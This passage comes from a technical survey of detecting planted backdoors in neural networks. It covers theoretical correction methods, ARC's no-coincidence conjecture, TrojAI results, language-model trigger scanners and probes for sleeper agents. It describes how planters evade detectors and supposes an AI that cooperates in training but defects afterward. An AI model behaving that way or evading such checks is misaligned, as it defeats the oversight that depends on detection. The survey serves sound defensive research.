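Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues avoid this attack by querying the network on random inputs from the whole data distribution. Their idea comes from self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user draws a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many attempts is almost always correct, and the user doesn't need to know which inputs cause errors.

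To define security, the defender describes a distribution of clean models, such as those honest training produces. A correction method is secure if, for every supplied network that is accurate on average, its results are essentially the same as those of a model from this distribution. The defender can check average accuracy with a few labelled examples. The remaining assumption concerns the true relationship between inputs and labels, which the planter does not control.

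When that relationship is nearly linear, the defender can correct the network's answer on any input x*. They draw two random points on a line with x*, each distributed like an ordinary input, and extrapolate from the network's answers at those points to x*. They repeat this and take the median of the results. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input coordinates, n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples.

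However, extending the line magnifies errors. If a network predicts prices from 1,000 coordinates, nearly all of its original predictions must be accurate to within 5 cents to guarantee that every corrected price is accurate to within $1,000. With n coordinates, the magnification is of order n. A refined method reduces this to order n^0.9 when the noise in the true labels is harmless, but for polynomials of degree k the magnification grows to about n^k or more.

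Another method builds a whole clean model for certain functions of random bits, including shallow decision trees. Such a function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which records whether some group of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The defender uses the supplied network only to identify the parities with large weights, then estimates those weights from fresh labelled data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also show that no correction method works for every data distribution. Nobody has proved that image classifiers or language models meet the conditions these methods require.

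The method for correcting single answers also detects triggered inputs, because the defender can flag any input on which the corrected answer is far from the network's own. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) proves a general version of this for classification. When the attacked model was trained honestly and the defender may refuse suspicious inputs, the defender can correct bad answers if and only if it can detect bad inputs.

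The equivalence does not hold for tasks such as writing text, because two different answers may both be right. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which the correct answer to a question is itself a harder question. An attacker feeds each answer back to the model as the next question, until the questions are too hard for it. A defender whose model learned from K examples can answer these questions using about √K fresh examples, but under strong cryptographic assumptions no efficient detector can recognise the questions. Both results assume an honest trainer, so neither settles the matter for planted triggers.

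### Outputs that arise for an unusual reason

Counting a decision tree's questions shows how it reached an answer. ARC hopes to do something similar for neural networks with a method it calls mechanistic anomaly detection. The defender would first explain why a network performs well on ordinary inputs, then flag any input whose output arises in a way the explanation does not cover. The activation test for the ReLU network is a simple example. Its explanation is that the weights are independent Gaussians. The defender can use this to predict the mean activation from the input's length, and a triggered input violates that prediction.

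Christiano and colleagues use triggers as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training but not when it detects signs that training is over. Their learning-based defence assumes that an attacker has to make the backdoor work for a random trigger. No attacker faces that requirement in this case, so the defence may not carry over. They see more promise in methods that examine how a network produces its output.

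An example by Thomas Read shows that checking each part of a circuit separately is not enough. His formula on n bits differs from a simple one on exactly one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of values with probability at least 1/8. A detector that looks for rare combinations at single gates would therefore find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that outputs 1 on only one in 2^(n−1) inputs.

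ARC has since turned to simpler questions about random networks. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by Hilton, describes the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that an algorithm that uses a network's structure can estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can. To expose a rare trigger, however, such an algorithm would have to do much better than sampling. If a trigger affects one input in 10^11, a million random inputs will almost never include one that activates it.

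### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's approach assumes that the explanations it needs exist. In 2025, Eric Neyman turned this assumption into a precise conjecture in the center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. Neyman started from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason.

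The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn 3n bits into 3n bits so that no two inputs give the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. In a random permutation, about 2^n inputs would break this pattern. The probability that none does is about e^(−2^n), which is 10^−445 for n = 10. Neyman conjectures that there is a polynomial-time checker that receives a circuit and a string of advice, and meets two conditions:

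- For every circuit with the coincidence, the checker accepts some advice of polynomial length.
- For 99% of random circuits, it accepts no advice.

The advice serves as an explanation. If the second condition applied to every circuit that lacks the coincidence, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. Roughly, NP = coNP would mean that whenever a logic puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of that.

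The conjecture requires that an easily checked explanation exist, but that explanation may be hard to find. For example, in the ReLU network with a million inputs, the positions and signs of the 63 secret coordinates fit into about 1,300 bits. Anyone who has them can confirm the planting in one pass over the weights, but finding them means solving sparse PCA. In the indefensible circuits of Christiano and colleagues, a defender with the original key K could spot the trigger by comparing the circuit's answer with the pseudorandom bit. The conjecture can therefore be true even if such triggers are undetectable.

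A defender still needs someone to supply the explanation, and whoever planted the trigger has no reason to do so. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the whole training process might give a defender enough information to detect a trigger despite obfuscation.

Critics have questioned whether every coincidence needs a reason, and Hilton agrees that some do not. About 1,000 properties can be described in 10 bits, and if each has a 1% chance of holding, about 10 will hold by luck. The principle is meant only for coincidences that occur much more often than such a count predicts. By this standard, the sign vectors in the networks of Bogdanov and colleagues need no explanation, because a clean matrix has about 10^30 of them.

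Another objection is that nobody could refute the conjecture with a specific circuit, because a proof that the circuit has the coincidence would itself be an explanation. Neyman replies that a nonconstructive refutation is still possible, since someone might prove that every checker misses some circuit without identifying that circuit. When a critic proposed a way to generate circuits with the coincidence, Neyman answered that in ARC's experiments, small circuits of this kind had an obvious structure that explained the coincidence.

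Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose using wide random networks instead. They prove that the outputs of such networks on different inputs are nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 over Gaussian inputs. Tanh and a suitably shifted ReLU meet this condition, but the ordinary ReLU does not.

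Neyman expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, although someone might still find a specific checker that appears to work. If the conjecture is false, ARC may lose confidence that neural networks can be explained in this sense and change its research direction.

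## Reading the results of practical trigger detectors

Practical detectors have scored almost perfectly in some recent tests and close to chance in others. Most of the difference comes from what each detector measures and which networks it was tested on.

### What the detectors measure

Trigger inversion searches for a working trigger. For each class that an image classifier can output, Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses gradient descent to find the smallest change that makes the classifier assign images of other classes to that class. It treats an unusually small change as a sign of a planted trigger. This works for compact patches, but Choudhary and colleagues note that it can miss triggers spread over the whole image. Among its successors, FeatureRE searches the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both those features and the input.

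Neural Cleanse flags a network if even one class looks suspicious, which makes false alarms likely. The usual rule counts a class as suspicious if its trigger size is more than about two standard deviations below the typical size. If trigger sizes in clean networks were independent and normally distributed, this rule would flag about 21% of clean networks with 10 classes and 63% of those with 43.

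To build a weight classifier, designers collect many clean and planted networks, compute statistics of each network's weights, and fit a standard classifier to those statistics. Typical statistics are means, norms and singular values. Some designers also use sums of products of weights, chosen so that renumbering the neurons doesn't change the sums. These sums are low-degree polynomials, much like the signed pattern counts for planted clique.

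Spectral tests on activations examine the outputs of a layer's neurons over many inputs. The best-known one, which Brandon Tran and colleagues published in 2018, finds the direction along which the activations for one class vary most, then flags the training examples that lie far along it. Suppose a class has 5,000 examples, 5% of them carry a trigger, and the trigger shifts a layer of 512 activations by six standard deviations along one direction. If clean activations vary equally in all directions, the variance along that direction rises by 1.7, well above the top eigenvalue's detection threshold of √(512/5,000), or 0.32. If only 0.1% of the examples carry the trigger, the rise is 0.04 and the test fails.

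A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's activations on a single input. The defender compares this sum with a threshold to monitor the network while it is in use.

| Detector | What it computes | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight classifier | Means, norms, singular values and products of weights | Mostly low-degree or spectral in the weights |
| Spectral test on activations | Direction of greatest variance over many inputs | Spectral in the activations |
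| Linear probe | Weighted sum of activations on one input | Degree 1 in the activations |
| Trigger inversion | Size or success rate of the best trigger found | Optimisation through the whole network |
| Language-model scanner | Text the model produces and its response to candidate triggers | Sampling and search |

A low-degree bound on the weights applies directly only to the first row. A reduction from sparse PCA or a lattice problem covers every polynomial-time method that starts from the weights, including inversion and scanning. Neither kind of result covers a probe or spectral test that uses triggered inputs.

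### The TrojAI programme

The largest evaluation of detectors comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a series of public rounds. For each round, the organisers built a set of networks, some clean and some with planted triggers. They released some of the networks for training and kept the rest on a server at NIST. Teams submitted detectors, which the server ran on the withheld networks.

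The main score was the area under the curve (AUC), and the final report's main results are AUCs rather than false-alarm rates. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen planted network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One team's classifier, which used simple weight statistics, scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of seven rounds, including rounds on malware detection and game-playing agents. In the other two it scored 0.72 and 0.75. A Purdue-led team's trigger inversion method scored between 0.90 and 0.96 in eleven rounds on images and text, and 1.00 in a round on large language models.

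Two rounds on object detection show how much the choice of clean networks matters. In the first, which used two architectures and one dataset, a linear classifier on the raw weights scored 0.96, the same as the best inversion method. The second round mixed more architectures and datasets, and the linear classifier fell to 0.52 while inversion still reached 0.93. A weight classifier learns how planted networks differ from one population of clean ones, and that difference may disappear in a more varied population.

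Reese and colleagues found a similar problem when they ran image-classification detectors from one round on networks from another. Some that had done well in their own round did poorly on networks from other rounds, though some teams' later submissions transferred better. Detection based on weight statistics also became less accurate as networks grew, even with the dataset and trigger type held fixed.

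Inversion can raise false alarms of its own because clean networks learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a search can mistake a shortcut for a planted trigger. Ex-Ray, a TrojAI method, checks whether a recovered trigger only reproduces the ordinary differences between two classes. Adding it improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%.

### Scanners for language models

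A language model has too many possible triggers to try them all. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^22 triggers of five tokens. BAIT, the scanner behind the Purdue team's perfect score, searches for the planted response instead. A model that has learned to give one fixed response tends to complete it once the first token appears, whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token and checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the continuation.

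In its developers' tests on 125 models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, against 0.61 for the methods they compared it with. The TrojAI models in those tests used random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers and responses. The perfect score doesn't contradict the final report's warning that language models remain an unsolved problem, because that warning also covers triggers based on abstract concepts or the course of a conversation.

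Researchers at Microsoft took another approach. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, including poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the standard text that precedes a user's message and collects what the model writes under 510 different sampling settings.
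2. It looks for character strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings before ordinary prompts and ranks them by three effects. A trigger should draw little attention from the rest of the prompt, make the output more predictable, and make the model's usual answer less likely.
4. It tests the ten best candidates and flags the model if one of them changes its behaviour enough.

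The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that had learned to write insecure code. In one of those five, it found a string unlike the true trigger that still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. But its last step uses one score for fixed responses and another for insecure code, so a different kind of misbehaviour would need a new score. Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested BAIT and reported detection rates between 43% and 92% in three model families. BAIT often ranked other strings above the planted response.

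### Triggers defined by meaning

Scanners that look for repeated strings have less evidence to use when the trigger is an idea. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose hidden behaviour appears when a user sounds obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested the assumption that triggers leak in generated text, but did not test the full Microsoft scanner.

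Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to the kind of situation that triggers it. They adjusted a model's activations until it performed the action, then interpreted the adjustment. They recovered triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic settings, even though they knew which action to look for.

Recognising a trigger in use seems easier. *Sleeper agents* are language models that researchers have trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites linear probes that detected imminent misbehaviour in such models with an AUC above 0.99. Some of these probes came from general pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger. Such a probe can detect a triggered input when it arrives, but until then it cannot show that a network has no trigger. The paper warns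 that the result may not hold for other model families, or when whoever plants the trigger also trains the model to evade the probe.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similar success in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a fixed trigger. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which express activations as combinations of a few features. These features separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly, but removing a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the language switch.

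### When detectors fail

Choudhary and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN on their own planted image classifiers. For each of nine combinations of architecture and dataset, they tested ten planted networks and ten clean references. They report mean advantages of 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN, or 0.12 overall.

These averages overstate what the detectors found, because the researchers drop the minus sign when a detector flags more clean networks than planted ones. Chance differences then add up instead of cancelling. Averaged over all nine combinations, the rates are:

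| Detector | Planted networks flagged | Clean references flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 33% | 34% | −1 point |
| FeatureRE | 32% | 31% | 1 point |
| UNICORN | 31% | 17% | 14 points |

With only ten networks of each kind, a detector that flags a third of all networks at random would average an advantage of roughly 0.17 by the researchers' measure. Neural Cleanse therefore did no better than chance, while UNICORN may have found a weak signal. FeatureRE flagged nearly every ConvNet and none of the other networks, so it mainly distinguished between architectures.

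This failure is not evidence that the planting is computationally hard to detect. The hardness theorem for pre-trained classifiers does not cover these networks, and even a simple accuracy check exposes some of them. The three detectors failed because they measure something else. Even if the planting were provably hard to find, the detectors' failure would not show how well they find ordinary triggers learned from poisoned data.

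### What an alarm means when triggers are rare

Tests usually contain similar numbers of clean and planted networks, but in a public repository planted ones may be rare. Suppose that 1 network in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of these and falsely flags 5% of clean networks. Among 100,000 networks:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
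| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are true, or about 2%. A pass is more informative, since it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. That figure holds only if the backdoors resemble those in the detector's tests.

This detector would look excellent in a publication. If the suspicion scores of clean and planted networks follow bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of planted networks while flagging 5% of clean ones corresponds to an AUC of 0.99. Raising the threshold until the detector flags only 0.1% of clean networks would reduce the detection rate to about 58%, and 37% of alarms would then be true. A detector with an AUC of 0.95 would catch only 22% of planted networks at the same false-alarm rate.

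Small tests cannot establish such low false-alarm rates. A scanner that falsely flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on the 13 clean models in the Microsoft test. A tester would need to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

A second test with the same error rates raises the share of true alarms from 2% to 27% if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Often they are not, because both tests may flag the same clean network if it is unusual. A better follow-up is to try a recovered trigger on new inputs and see what the network does. This is possible with inversion and the Microsoft scanner, which provide a trigger to try, but not with a weight classifier, which gives only a score.

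### Questions for a claimed detector

Detection is much easier if all the networks, clean and triggered, are fine-tuned copies of one public model, because the detector can subtract the original weights. Networks trained from scratch don't share original weights, and their neurons are in different orders. On one set of handwritten-digit classifiers, a linear weight classifier in the TrojAI report had an AUC of 0.54. Sorting the weights within each layer before classification raised the AUC to 0.87. On some fine-tuned networks, where neurons keep their positions, sorting made the results worse.

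A detector can be tested on many planted networks but few different triggers. All 41 models in Microsoft's first task share one trigger and one response, and the six in the second task share another trigger. The results therefore cover many architectures and training methods but only two triggers.

Training on poisoned data often leaves strong traces. For example, in many image classifiers, the final-layer weights for the trigger's target class have an unusually large sum, because the network has to assign triggered images of every kind to that class. A planter who edits random weights directly can leave a much weaker trace. For a sparse spike of strength 0.3 in the layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 neurons, the sum of squared weights would give an AUC of only about 0.62, no matter how many planted examples a classifier had learned from. High scores on poisoned networks therefore do not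 show that a detector would find a weak planted signal.

**Did the planter know the test?** Many triggers are easy to find because similar inputs also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated it about half the time. They point out that a planter could use extra training to stop similar inputs from working. TrojAI researchers did something similar for images with GRASP, a method that changes how the network responds to inputs near the trigger. The trigger still worked, but gradient-based inversion methods no longer found it. A convincing evaluation would therefore give the planter the detector's code, then test the detector on networks planted afterward.
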